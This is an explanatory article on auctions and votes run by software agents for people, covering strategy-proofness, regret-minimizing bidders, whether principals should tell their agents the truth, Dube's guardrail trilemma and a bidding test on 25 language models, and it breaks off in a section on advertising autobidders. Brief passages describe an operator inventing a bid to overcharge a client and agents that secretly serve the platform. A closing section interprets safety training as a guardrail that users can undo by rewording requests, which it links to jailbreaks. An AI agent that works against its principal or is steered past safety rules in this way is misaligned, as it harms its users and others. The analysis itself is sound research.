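# Auctions and voting with software agents that act for people

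## Allocation by auction and by vote, and what changes when agents take part

Auctions and votes both turn the wishes of several people into one outcome. An auction decides who gets an item and at what price, while a vote picks an option that applies to everybody. Historically, people mostly bid and voted in person, but software increasingly does it for them in advertising auctions, online markets, matching schemes and some collective decisions. Economists worked out the standard rules for people who know what they want and act for themselves, so this section explains how the rules work in that setting before adding software.

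Three people want the same second-hand desk lamp. It is worth 10 euros to Ruth, meaning she would pay at most 10. It is worth 7 to Tom and 4 to Ines. None of them has time for an auction, so each sends an agent, which is software that bids on its owner's behalf. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the organisation that builds and runs it, and sometimes the operator also runs the auction. The mechanism is the set of rules that turns bids or votes into an outcome and any payments.

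Here, "report" means what Ruth tells her agent about her wishes, and "bid" means what the agent then submits to the auction (in a vote, its "ballot"). Economists often call the bid itself a report, because a person who bids in person makes only one statement. When an agent bids for Ruth, she and the agent each make a statement, and the two can differ.

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI agent" only for autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve its principal's goals. Most of what follows also applies to much simpler programs that act for a principal, such as a script that raises a bid in fixed steps up to a limit.

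### Bidding for one item

In a second-price auction, every agent submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the three agents bid 10, 7 and 4 euros, Ruth gets the lamp and pays 7, which leaves her 3 euros better off. Tom and Ines pay nothing.

Bidding the full 10 is safe for Ruth because her agent's bid affects only whether she wins, while the price comes from someone else's bid. If the lamp is worth v to a bidder and the highest bid among the others is m, the bidder gains v − m by winning and nothing by losing.

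- If m is below v, winning is worthwhile. Every bid above m wins at the same price, and v is such a bid.
- If m is above v, winning would cost more than the lamp is worth. A bid of v loses, which is the better result.

If m equals v, the bidder does equally well by winning or losing. So no other bid can do better than v, whatever the rivals do, and many can do worse. If Ruth's agent had bid 8, she would still have paid 7. If it had bid 6, she would have lost the lamp and her gain of 3 euros. Tom's agent could have won by bidding 11, but Tom would then have paid 10 for a lamp worth 7 to him.

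A first-price auction differs only in that the winner pays its own bid. Ruth gains nothing if her agent bids her full value of 10, even if it wins. It has to bid less, and how much less depends on how it expects the others to bid. Suppose each agent knows only that the other two values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. Suppose also that both rivals bid two thirds of their value. A rival then bids below b whenever its value is below 3b/2, so the chance of beating both is proportional to b². The expected gain for an agent with value v is proportional to (v − b)b², which is largest at b = 2v/3. Each agent therefore does best by bidding two thirds of its value if the others do so too. The three agents bid 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67, and Ruth wins and pays 6.67.

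That result requires every agent to hold the same correct beliefs about the others. If Ruth's agent underestimated its rivals and bid 4.50, the lamp would go to Tom, who values it less than she does. A first-price auction also rewards bidders for putting effort into guessing how rivals will bid.

An ascending clock auction gives nearly the same result as a sealed second-price auction. The price starts at zero and rises in small steps, agents drop out when they like, and the last one left buys at the price where the clock stopped. Ines's agent leaves at 4 and Tom's at 7, so Ruth pays 7, give or take a step. As in the sealed auction, an agent does best to stay in until the price reaches its person's value, because staying longer risks buying at a loss and leaving earlier gives up a possible gain. The clock auction is more private, since nobody in it learns that Ruth would have gone to 10, which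 the auctioneer would see in a sealed bid.

The match holds when each person knows what the item is worth to them and learns nothing about that from the others. In an auction for a drilling licence, a rival's early exit gives the other bidders information about the oil, and the two auctions can then give different results. Some open auctions also work differently from the clock. *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation* (Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, 2006), a survey of how groups of agents divide things up, distinguishes ascending (English) auctions from descending (Dutch) ones. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. An agent must therefore choose its price before seeing what any rival would pay, as in a first-price auction.

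### Ranking several options

Some decisions have no item to hand over and no price. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines must choose between a boat trip, a museum and a picnic for a day out together. Each submits a ranked ballot, which lists the options from best to worst. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each ballot that ranks it first, 1 point for each that ranks it second and none for last place. The option with the most points wins. (With k options, first place earns k − 1 points and each lower place earns one point less.) In this example, ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet.

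Ruth and Tom both prefer the picnic, then the museum, then the boat trip. Ines prefers the museum, then the boat trip, then the picnic. On honest ballots, the museum and the picnic tie at 4 points, and the museum wins the tie-break. But Ruth can get the picnic instead by moving the museum to the bottom of her ballot. Tom has the same incentive, and Ines can change her own ballot in response.

| Ballots | Boat trip | Museum | Picnic | Winner |
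|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 1 | 4 | 4 | Museum, on the tie-break |
| Ruth puts the museum last | 2 | 3 | 4 | Picnic |
| Ruth and Tom both put the museum last | 3 | 2 | 4 | Picnic |
| They do, and Ines puts the boat trip first | 4 | 1 | 4 | Boat trip, on the tie-break |

In the bottom row, each person has a sensible reason to cast the false ballot, and the group ends up with the boat, which two of the three like least.

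### Strategy-proofness and its limits

A mechanism is strategy-proof if participants do best by submitting their true preferences, whatever the others do. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but the first-price auction and the Borda count are not. This property is attractive for delegation because software that bids in a strategy-proof auction needs to know what the item is worth to its principal but doesn't have to predict rivals' bids.

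Theorists can study honest mechanisms without losing much generality because of a result called the revelation principle. Whatever the mechanism, if each participant does as well as possible given how the others play, a second mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking participants to state their preferences. In this second mechanism, honesty is best for each participant as long as the others are honest. The proof shows how to build it. In the first-price example, the auctioneer collects values instead of bids, multiplies each by two thirds, and runs the first-price auction on the results. If Ruth states 10, the auctioneer enters 6.67 for her. She would have chosen that bid herself, so she gains nothing by stating another number if the others are honest.

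This incentive to be honest is weaker than strategy-proofness, because honesty is a participant's best strategy only if the others are honest too. The construction gives full strategy-proofness only if each participant in the original mechanism already had a strategy that was best whatever the others did.

An agent could do the multiplication in that example. One can read the revelation principle as a theorem about ideal agents, each of which plays exactly the strategy its principal would have picked with enough skill and time. Actual agents may play a different strategy, and in that case the principle doesn't guarantee that Ruth should be honest with her agent.

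For votes there is a hard limit. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in the 1970s, that a voting rule meeting the following conditions is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins, or fails to be strategy-proof:

- the rule picks a single winner from ranked ballots, with no element of chance;
- voters may hold and submit any ranking of the options;
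- at least three options can win.

Under a rule that is not strategy-proof, there is at least one set of preferences at which some voter gains from a false ballot. The theorem does not establish how often such cases arise or how hard they are to spot, and both matter once software looks for them. A rule can also be strategy-proof when one of the theorem's conditions is dropped, as majority rule is when there are only two options. The theorem does not cover the second-price auction because the auction assumes restricted preferences: everyone prefers to pay less, and losing bidders do not care which rival gets the lamp. Payments can also make collective decisions strategy-proof, as with the Clarke tax, which charges voters whose ballots change the outcome.

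### Three links at which a preference can get lost

How well the auction reflects Ruth's wish for the lamp now depends on her report, her agent's bid, and the operator's own interests. Each of these can distort her wish, and a strategy-proof mechanism protects against only some of the distortions.

Ruth must first tell her agent what she wants, and people often cannot state this in full. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a home seller, who mainly trades a high price against a quick sale, with a buyer, who may care about light, parks, age and number of rooms, and has never put some of these wishes into words. Ruth might tell her agent that the lamp is worth "about 8" to her when she means 10. This does no harm against Tom's 7, but she would lose the lamp to a rival at 9. An incomplete report can also decide a vote. If Ruth says only that she wants the picnic, her agent has to fill in the rest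 of the ballot. The museum wins if the agent ranks it second, but the picnic wins if the agent ranks the boat trip second. A principal may also misreport on purpose, to steer an agent whose behaviour she has learned to predict.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish limits on what a principal can express from an agent's errors in interpreting what the principal did express. They expect better models to reduce these errors, but problems caused by vague or missing instructions may persist. An agent can also understand its principal perfectly and still submit a bad bid. Suppose Ruth truthfully reports a value of 10, and her agent applies the two-thirds rule from first-price auctions in a second-price auction. It bids 6.67 and loses to Tom's bid of 7. The lamp goes to Tom, who values it less, even though the mechanism is strategy-proof and Ruth's report was true.

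The losses hardest for a principal to notice are those caused by the operator acting in its own interest. Suppose one company runs the auction and all three agents, and keeps a percentage of the sale price. It knows from Ruth's report that she would pay 10. If it invents a bid of 9.90, Ruth still wins but pays 9.90 instead of 7, and nothing in the result makes her suspicious. Honest bidding was safe because the price came from a real rival's bid. Chevaleyre and colleagues note that bidders have an incentive to bid truthfully only if the auctioneer follows the rules, and they count the difficulty of finding a trustworthy auctioneer among the arguments against central auctions.

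It therefore matters who owns the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to users as a bowling alley lends shoes, from a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user carries from site to site. The platform's agent is easy to set up and has access to the platform's data and tools, but it may steer users towards what suits the platform. The user's own agent should be better aligned with the user, but a platform may limit its access and a specialised rival may outperform it. Neither is plainly better for the user.

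### From the Contract Net to language models

Computer scientists adopted auctions long before anyone worried about these conflicts. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) uses bidding to share out work in a network of processors. A node with a task, called the manager, broadcasts a description of the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Suitable nodes bid, and the manager awards the contract. In the paper's worked example, a simulated network for mapping vehicle traffic, a manager without sensors looks for signal data. Another node bids by sending its position and a list of its three sensors, and the manager awards it a contract for two of them. The bid contains no price. All the nodes were working on one common problem, so a node had no motive to exaggerate its sensors, and no question of loyalty arose at any of the three links.

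That motive appears once the software agents have different owners. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied this case in *Rules of Encounter* (MIT Press, 1994). They wanted to give designers at rival manufacturers a choice of interaction rules and explain the properties of each. One of their examples is a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers for each call. Carrying the call costs the three carriers 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the 18-cent carrier's computer may bid 21 to get a better margin and lose the call to a carrier with higher costs. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, the computer has no reason to bid anything but 18. It wins and receives 20. The caller gets honest bids but pays 2 cents a minute more than the cheapest carrier's cost.

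Rosenschein and Zlotkin also showed how an agent can gain by lying when bargaining without money. Two delivery agents meet at a post office and redistribute their letters to save walking. In one case, if both declare their letters honestly, they toss a coin to decide who walks the full round of 8 units, so each expects to walk 4. An agent that hides one of its letters can claim that its own job is too short to justify the full round. The other agent then delivers all the declared letters, and the liar walks only 2 units to deliver the hidden one. Letting the agents bargain over lotteries removed the gain in this case. The liar now has a 3/8 chance of walking the full round and otherwise still walks 2 units, for an average of 4.25, slightly worse than honesty. Lotteries removed the gain from lying for only some types of task.

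The Trading Agent Competition moved the subject from worked examples to contests. Stone and Greenwald, in *The First International Trading Agent Competition*, compared 12 of the 22 entries at the first contest, in Boston in July 2000. Each program played a travel agent that bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment for its clients in many simultaneous auctions, and its score was the clients' satisfaction minus what it had spent. Peter Wurman, one of the organisers, said in the University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* that the wider ambition was for a person to tell the agent "just enough about what you want" and leave the choices to it. In the contest, the organisers gave each program its clients' preferences as data, so the results tested bidding skill but showed little about how people report their preferences to an agent.

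A 2006 survey by Chevaleyre and colleagues covered problems ranging from allocating satellite time to scheduling factories. They pointed out that results from game theory may not hold when agents lack the computing power to find the best strategy. They also wrote that firms still delegated little of their industrial purchasing to trading agents, and that capturing preferences was the "Achilles' heel" in this area.

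Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, argued that people are poor approximations of the perfectly rational agent in economic models, but that designers could build software that comes closer. Economic theories of how to design rules might then fit machines better than they fit people. Laboratory experiments can now test whether language models bid as those theories prescribe.

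Language models have changed how people report their preferences more than they have changed the auction itself. Earlier systems took input in a fixed form, such as a number or a purchase history. Shahidi and colleagues describe a study in which workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, wrote down which tasks they like. One wanted games and puzzles, and refused anything that took longer than 30 minutes, paid less than $10 an hour or involved audio recordings. A language model could use that description to rank the tasks on offer, and could reasonably infer that this worker would also dislike recording video. The inference is probably right, but an agent that acts on it submits a preference that the worker never stated.

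### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can prove which report, bid or ballot is best under stated assumptions, but not whether a given agent meets them. Simulations show where learning agents' bids settle over thousands of encounters with one another, but only for the learning rules the researchers programmed. In laboratory experiments, researchers usually set the values, so they can measure how far a particular language model, or a person using one, departs from the best choice. Market trials attach real goods and money to the reports, so they are a better guide to whether principals get things they want. Researchers can observe operators and agents at full scale in deployed systems, but outsiders rarely know what the principals wanted, so they have trouble distinguishing a bad bid from one that reflects an unusual taste.

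## Theory: should people tell their own bidding agent the truth?

In a strategy-proof auction, Ruth's agent can do no better than to bid what the lamp is worth to her. This property covers only the agent's bids, so it doesn't settle what Ruth should tell the agent. Theorists have found that honesty is the best policy with some agents but leaves people worse off with others, even though an agent needs to know what its user wants. Honesty can fail in this way even when the auction is strategy-proof.

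### Agents that learn by minimizing regret

An advertiser typically enters the value of a click once, and an agent then bids in thousands of auctions. Theorists often model the agent as learning from experience and measure how well it learns by its regret. Regret is what the best fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids, minus what the agent earned. If an agent earned 40 euros over 100 auctions and the best fixed bid, 6 euros, would have earned 55, its regret is 15 euros. A regret-minimizing agent is one whose regret per auction shrinks towards zero as the auctions go on.

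The standard example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which works as follows:

1. List the permitted bids, from zero up to the value that the principal reported, and give each a weight of 1.
2. Draw a bid at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
3. After the auction, work out what every bid on the list would have earned against the rivals' actual bids.
4. Multiply each bid's weight by e^(η × earnings), where η is a small number called the learning rate.
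5. Return to step 2 for the next auction.

Suppose the reported value is 1, the permitted bids are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and η is 0.1. In a second-price auction, a rival bids 0.4. The three bids above 0.4 would each have earned 0.6, so their weights rise to about 1.06, while the two losing bids keep a weight of 1. The agent's chance of picking each winning bid rises from 20% to 20.5%. After 100 such auctions, the agent picks one of the losing bids less than 0.2% of the time.

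In this example the three winning bids earned the same amount, so the algorithm has no basis for weighting one above another. It also leaves a bid's weight unchanged when that bid would have earned nothing.

### Why learning does not reach truthful bids

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two people who each report a value to a regret-minimizing agent. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions, while each person's value stays the same. Kolumbus and Nisan chose these agents partly because bids in large advertising auctions look largely consistent with this kind of learning.

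In the simulations of a second-price auction between agents with values 1 and 0.5, the stronger agent ends up winning but pays only about 0.27 on average, rather than the 0.5 it would pay if both agents bid their true values. At the start, both agents bid more or less at random. The weaker agent bids its full 0.5 at least as often as anything else, because no other bid can earn more. The stronger agent loses to those bids when it bids low, so it gives its low bids less weight and soon almost always bids above 0.5. From then on, every bid the weaker agent could make would earn zero, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5. An even spread would average 0.25. The simulated average is slightly higher because the weaker agent won a few early auctions with its higher bids, and those bids kept the extra weight they gained.

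Kolumbus and Nisan proved that when two multiplicative-weights agents compete in a second-price auction, in the limit the agent with the higher reported value always wins and pays on average strictly less than the other's reported value. Truthful bidding is one equilibrium of this auction, but in others the loser bids too little, and nothing in the learning process leads agents to the truthful one. Simulations with other regret-minimizing algorithms gave average prices of 0.26 to 0.27.

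This gives people a reason to lie to their agents. A person with value 0.4 whose rival has value 0.5 loses every auction if he reports honestly. If he reports 1, his agent becomes the stronger bidder, wins, and pays about 0.27, which leaves him 0.13 better off each time. Similarly, if Ruth and Tom competed for a long series of lamps, Tom could report 20 instead of his true value of 7. He would get the lamps for about 5.40 each, although Ruth values them more.

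Exaggerating is risky because Ruth may exaggerate too. The winner pays at least roughly half of what the loser reported, so if Ruth reports 16 and Tom reports much more, Tom wins but pays more than 8 euros a lamp and loses money. Kolumbus and Nisan found many combinations of reports in which neither person would want to change their own report, and no natural way to pick one, so they could not predict the seller's revenue.

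Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues later extended this result to a broad class of strategy-proof auctions without randomness in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024), but found that it depends on how fast the two agents learn. If the weaker agent learns sufficiently faster than the stronger one, it reaches truthful bids before it gets shut out. The paper also cites earlier work in which each bidder's value changes from one auction to the next. Agents do learn to be truthful in that setting, because each of them sometimes wins and sometimes loses. The problem arises when the same bidder ranks highest every time.

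Their remedy is to add chance to the auction. For example, the seller could occasionally pick one bidder at random, draw a random price, and sell if the agent's bid is at least that price. An agent that bids too low then misses some good purchases, so it keeps getting useful feedback even if it loses every ordinary auction. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that with a suitable auction of this type, the gain from misreporting to one's agent vanishes in the long run. The drawback for the seller is that it sometimes sells to a bidder with a lower value. If the seller has to keep the same rules over all T auctions, its revenue falls short of a truthful second-price auction's by an amount that can grow like T^(3/4). If it can instead start with a phase that includes chance and then switch to ordinary second-price auctions, the shortfall grows only like √T, apart from smaller factors.

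### Honest reports in first-price auctions

The first-price auction is not strategy-proof, but it turns out better than the second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan found that with values of 1 and 0.5, the stronger agent ends up winning at a price of about 0.5. The winner pays its own bid, so a bid of 0.8 earns visibly less than a bid of 0.6, and the stronger agent keeps lowering its bids. When they fall below 0.5, the weaker agent starts to win again and puts more weight on its higher bids. This feedback continues, unlike in the second-price auction, and the two pressures balance near 0.5.

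The two people therefore get the same result as in a textbook second-price auction, and have no reason to misreport except for gains that vanish over time. If Tom reports 20 here, his agent wins the lamps at about 10 euros each, and he loses 3 euros on each. The result has some practical relevance because online advertising has moved towards first-price auctions. Google's ad exchange switched to them from second-price auctions in 2019.

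The proof assumes two agents with fixed values and bids on a fine grid, such as whole cents. It also assumes that the agents are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose a bid whose past earnings fall clearly short of another's. Multiplicative weights has this property, but low regret alone is not enough. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two bidders who both have value 1. Their agents always match each other's bids, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, and a coin toss decides who gets the item. Each earns about 0.271 per auction, and no fixed bid would have earned more than 0.27, so neither agent has any regret. But the average price is 0.46 instead of 1. Agents programmed to follow this schedule, and to return to ordinary learning if the other deviates, would count as regret-minimizing, yet the seller would lose about half the price.

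The proof also assumes that the pattern of bids settles down. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that this assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative-weights agents. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that mean-based agents come to play an equilibrium in almost every round if at least two bidders share the highest value. They may not if only one bidder has the highest value, as Ruth does. In a counterexample with values 10, 7 and 7, the agents cycle forever, but the bidder with value 10 still wins every round of the cycle at 7, the price that Kolumbus and Nisan predict.

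A more serious limit is that the honest-reporting result for first-price auctions does not seem to extend to auctions with several slots. In one example, an auction sells two advertising slots, one of which gets half as many clicks as the other. Each bidder gets one slot and pays its own bid per click. If two advertisers both value a click at 1 and report honestly, the seller gets 31% of the total value. But one advertiser can do better by reporting as high a value as the system allows. The other's best response is then to report about 0.54, and the seller gets only 11%. If both report very high values, both lose money. These figures depend on a formula for the bids that fits the simulations closely but that Kolumbus and Nisan could not prove.

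### The game among the principals

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), a companion paper by Kolumbus and Nisan, extends the problem beyond auctions. Each person makes one report to an agent, the agents play some game against each other many times, and each person receives the average result, valued by their true preferences. The reports are so many moves in a second game, played among the people. Kolumbus and Nisan call it manipulation-free if nobody gains by lying when everybody else is honest.

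Their example with two competing firms explains why a firm can gain by misleading an agent that does its best for it. Each firm has an agent that decides how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost honestly, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. Suppose the first firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs 3/8. The agent produces 1/4, which is too much given the rival's output of 1/6. But the rival's agent reacts to the lower price by cutting its output to 1/8, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. The agent took the rival's output as given, whereas the firm could foresee that it would change. When both firms mislead their agents, they end up reporting a cost of 2/5, and each earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

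Other outcomes are possible. In some games with a dominant strategy, where one move is best whatever the other player does, misreports can leave both people better off. In certain two-player games of opposed interests, each person can gain by lying if the other is honest, but when both lie as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies a further complication, payments from one agent to another.

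### The gain from misreporting equals within-range regret

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, starts from a simpler agent called a "proxy", which is a fixed rule that turns each report into a bid. Ruth can choose her bid only through her report, so she is limited to the bids that some report would make her agent submit. Dube calls this set the agent's reach.

Write π(t) for the bid that the agent submits when Ruth reports t, v for her true value, and U(b) for what she can expect to gain from a bid of b. Then:

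- the most she can gain by misreporting is the largest U(π(t)) over all reports t, minus U(π(v));
- the agent's within-range regret is the largest U(b) over all bids b in its reach, minus U(π(v)).

As t runs through all possible reports, π(t) runs through exactly the bids in reach, so the two quantities are equal, which completes the proof. Ruth should be honest exactly when her agent is loyal, meaning that an honest report leads it to submit the best bid that any report could.

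Suppose an agent bids whatever value its principal reports in a first-price auction, against one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal values the item at 1. A bid of b wins with probability b and then earns 1 − b, so the expected gain is b(1 − b), which peaks at 0.25 when b = 0.5. If the principal reports honestly, the agent bids 1, which always wins but earns nothing. The within-range regret is therefore 0.25, and the principal can gain this full amount by reporting 0.5 instead.

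In a second-price auction the same agent is loyal, because the expected gain from a bid of b is b − b²/2, which is largest at b = 1, the honest report. But an agent that applies the two-thirds rule in such an auction, as Ruth's once did, is not loyal, because Ruth would have to report 15 to make it bid 10.

An agent can be loyal in this sense and still bid badly. If it bids 3 euros whatever Ruth tells it, it has no within-range regret, because no lie would get her a better bid. Its ordinary regret, measured against all possible bids, may still be large. Dube compared the two measures in 60,000 randomly generated games and found that within-range regret was strictly smaller in 58% of them. It averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64 for ordinary regret. A principal who looked only at ordinary regret would overestimate what a cleverer report could achieve.

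### Why the two theories favour opposite auctions

| How the agent bids | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| It bids the reported value | Report the true value | Report less than the true value |
| It learns by minimizing regret (two mean-based agents, fixed values) | Exaggeration can pay | Report the true value |

In a first-price auction, a bidder profits only by winning with a bid below the true value. If the agent bids the reported value, the principal has to report a lower one. A learning agent finds the lower bid itself, so a principal who also shaded the report would only risk losing auctions worth winning. In a second-price auction, no report beats the truth if the rival's bids are fixed, as in Dube's example. But Kolumbus and Nisan consider a rival that is also a learning agent. If an exaggerated report makes that rival lose every auction, it never learns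 to bid its full value, and the winner pays less than that value on average.

Dube presents the identity mainly as a generalization of the earlier results. It covers them only if one treats each agent's whole learning program as a single move and counts the rival's reaction as part of the outcome. On the usual measure, the honest agent with value 0.4 has no regret, because no permitted bid would have earned anything given how its rival bids. Its principal still gains 0.13 per auction by lying. A principal who checked the agent's regret against past auctions would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to gain by lying.

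So whether people should be honest with their agents depends on how the agent turns reports into bids and whether rivals' agents adapt, as well as on the auction's format. Both theories also assume that the agent tries to maximize value minus price, but many advertising agents instead try to stay within a budget or reach a target return. Agents that use other learning rules, such as Q-learning, can also behave differently.

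### Guardrails and the trilemma

Operators often limit what an agent may do. Dube models such a guardrail as a second rule that may replace the agent's chosen bid with another bid available to the agent. Suppose the agent in the first-price example now correctly bids half of the reported value, but a guardrail caps every bid at 40% of that value. With a true value of 1, an honest report yields a bid of 0.4 and an expected gain of 0.24. If the principal reports 1.25, the cap rises to 0.5, so the agent bids 0.5 and the expected gain returns to 0.25, its level without the guardrail. The guardrail was meant to make the agent more prudent, but the principal can undo it by reporting 1.25 times the true value.

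Dube shows that this is a case of a general conflict between three properties:

- **Binding:** on an honest report, the final bid differs from the best bid that the agent could reach without the guardrail.
- **Truthful:** with the guardrail in place, no other report does better than an honest one.
- **Capability-preserving:** some report still produces that best bid.

If there is only one best bid, no guardrail can be truthful, capability-preserving and binding at once. Suppose a guardrail is truthful and capability-preserving. Then the best bid is still in reach, and an honest report does as well as anything in reach. Since no other bid does equally well, the honest report must produce the best bid, so the guardrail isn't binding.

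The cap at 40% of the report is binding and capability-preserving, so it can't be truthful. A flat cap that allows no bid above 0.4 is binding and truthful, but the principal can't get around it and loses 0.01 in expected gain. Dube also proved a quantitative version, in which a guardrail that moves the honest bid away from the best one causes a loss of at least a certain size. The designer can choose only whether the principal bears that loss permanently or can recover it by misreporting. In this example, either cap puts 0.01 at stake, which is 4% of the best possible gain, so the trilemma can hold even when its effect is small.

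The principal's incentive to be honest also depends on when the operator applies the guardrail. If the agent knows which bids the operator allows and picks the best of them, the principal always does best by reporting honestly, although the guardrail may rule out some good bids. If a filter changes the bid after the agent has chosen it, the principal may have a reason to misreport.

### A test on 25 language models

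In July 2026 Dube tested this on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one competitor, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The instructions told the model to maximize the client's expected surplus. The best bid was always half the client's true value, which was 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300. Dube asked each model for a bid at 25 different reported values, from 50 to 650, and then applied a cap that the model did not know about. The cap left bids up to 40 unchanged and counted only 40% of any amount above 40.

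When a client with a value of 200 reported it honestly, a typical model bid 100. The cap reduced this bid to 64, giving the client an expected gain of 29.0 out of a possible 33.3. Reporting a value of 375 instead led to a final bid of about 99 and recovered nearly all of the difference.

All 25 models had positive within-range regret, averaging between 2.2 and 5.8 over the five values. Perfect play would have earned 37.5 on average, so the highest regret was about 15% of that. The best report was 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value. Seventeen models made identical bids throughout, so they all had a regret of 5.79 and a best report of 1.76 times the true value. The lowest figures came from smaller models that bid less accurately, so those figures don't indicate greater loyalty.

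Dube ran several variations, mostly on one model from each provider:

- **Second-price auction.** Without the cap, honest reports would have been best here, so any reason to inflate came from the cap alone. The best report was still 1.54 times the true value on average.
- **Menu of allowed bids.** Dube offered the models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four of the five chose half, which brought their within-range regret to zero. GPT-4o chose three quarters and had a regret of 9.39.
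- **Cap explained to the model.** Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 corrected for the cap almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected and did worse than when they knew nothing of it.
- **Flat cap of 40.** Applied to the bids of all 25 models, this removed every reason to misreport, at an average cost of 16.2 to the client.

The author designed the cap and applied it outside the models, so the main result follows largely from arithmetic. Any bidder that bids half of the reported value will show a regret of about 5.8 under this cap, whether or not it is a language model. The test does show that most current models find the best bid in a simple auction when they know the odds. It included no human principals, so it provides no evidence on whether people would discover that they could gain by inflating their reports. The menu variation is also weaker support for the theory than it looks,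 because it tested whether models can pick the best item from a list. The menu included the best bid for an honest report, so the guardrail took nothing away from a client who told the truth.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Dube's work is a single-author preprint. Its experiments use the author's own simulation software, and the code and data are in a public archive. The identity and the trilemma require little trust in the author, because a reader can check both proofs in a few minutes. The proofs are short because much of each result follows directly from the definitions. For example, a guardrail counts as binding whenever the honest bid misses the best one, even if the guardrail changed nothing.

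The theory assumes that each agent follows a fixed rule, but operators update their agents, so a report that was best last month may be wrong today. Dube suggests measuring within-range regret by sampling an agent's bids, and repeating the measurement once updates have changed its behaviour by more than a set amount. Calculating regret exactly is infeasible when there are very many possible reports, as there are for an agent that accepts free text. A principal who can neither see the agent's rule nor run such tests might do worse by guessing at a lie than by telling the truth.

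The identity also applies to one principal at a time, with the other agents' bids fixed at what they submit on honest reports. If every client inflates a report to get around a cap, the rivals' bids rise as well, and Dube leaves open where that ends. In one of the preprint's examples, two players earn 4 each if both take a risk and 3 each if both play safe. Each player's best reply to an honest opponent is to play safe, so a guardrail that rules out the risky move doesn't change that reply, but it lowers the best joint result from 8 to 6.

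The theory also assumes that the platform commits to running the auction and the agents as published, so it doesn't cover Ruth's worry about an operator that invents a bid of 9.90. Even an operator that follows its own rules can choose them to exploit a learning agent. Aggarwal and colleagues recount earlier results in which a seller takes nearly the whole value of the trade from regret-minimizing buyers, if the buyers' values change from round to round and their agents may bid above those values. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for learning algorithms that resist such a seller. Dube's results apply even to an agent that secretly serves the platform, because they cover any fixed rule, but the principal would first have to find out what the rule is. Dube calls certifying whose interest an agent serves the most consequential open problem in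 this framework. Designers of language-model agents that ask people about their preferences have tended to assume that people answer honestly.

Dube's most ambitious claim treats a language model's safety training as a guardrail. If the training changes the model's answer but leaves the best answer available under some other wording, Dube concludes, users have a reason to describe their wishes dishonestly. This would explain part of the appeal of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Dube acknowledges that this is an interpretation, and it fits the formal model only loosely. A bid cap turns a high bid into a lower one, so a principal can aim for a higher bid than she wants and end up with the one she wants. But a filter that blocks a dangerous text does not turn some other text into it. Jailbreaks tend to work because the model treats the same request differently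 when it is worded differently, and a guardrail that depends only on the finished output can't represent that.

The identity still holds despite this objection, because it applies to any fixed rule from reports to outputs, including one shaped by safety training. If a reworded request gets the user a better answer, honest wording was not the user's best choice. "Better" here means better for that user, and the theory does not account for the harm to others that a safety rule prevents. The experiment did not measure any model's safety training. Dube lists doing so, using a model's own refusals instead of an imposed cap, as an open problem.

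## Theory: bidding agents with budgets and return targets

Suppose Ruth now sells lamps online and pays a search engine to show her advertisements. She would find it hard to value one click, but she knows how much she can spend and roughly what she can afford to pay for each sale. An autobidder is an agent that takes limits like these and bids within them in advertising auctions. Unlike the agents in the previous section, it does not try to maximize value minus price. This difference affects how well a second-price auction works and whether advertisers should be honest with their agents.

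### What the advertiser enters

The oldest autobidders take a budget and try to get as many clicks as possible for it. Newer ones accept a target cost per sale, such as an average of at most 10 euros, or a target return, such as at least 5 euros of sales for each euro spent. An advertiser can combine a target with a budget.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, expressed all of these as one optimization problem. In its simplest version, each search triggers an auction for one advertising slot. For search j, write v_j for the number of sales that the agent expects from showing the advertisement, and p_j for the price of the slot. Let x_j be 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses. The agent then tries to

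- maximize the sum of v_j x_j (total expected sales),
- while keeping the sum of p_j x_j at or below B (the budget),
- and at or below T times the sum of v_j x_j (the target cost per sale).

A target return has the same form, with v_j as the expected sales revenue. Prices appear only in the constraints, so the agent treats money as free until a constraint stops it. Suppose Ruth sets a target of 10 euros per sale and no budget, and her agent can bid on three groups of searches:

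| Group of searches | Expected sales | Total price | Price per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brass desk lamp" | 10 | 50 | 5 |
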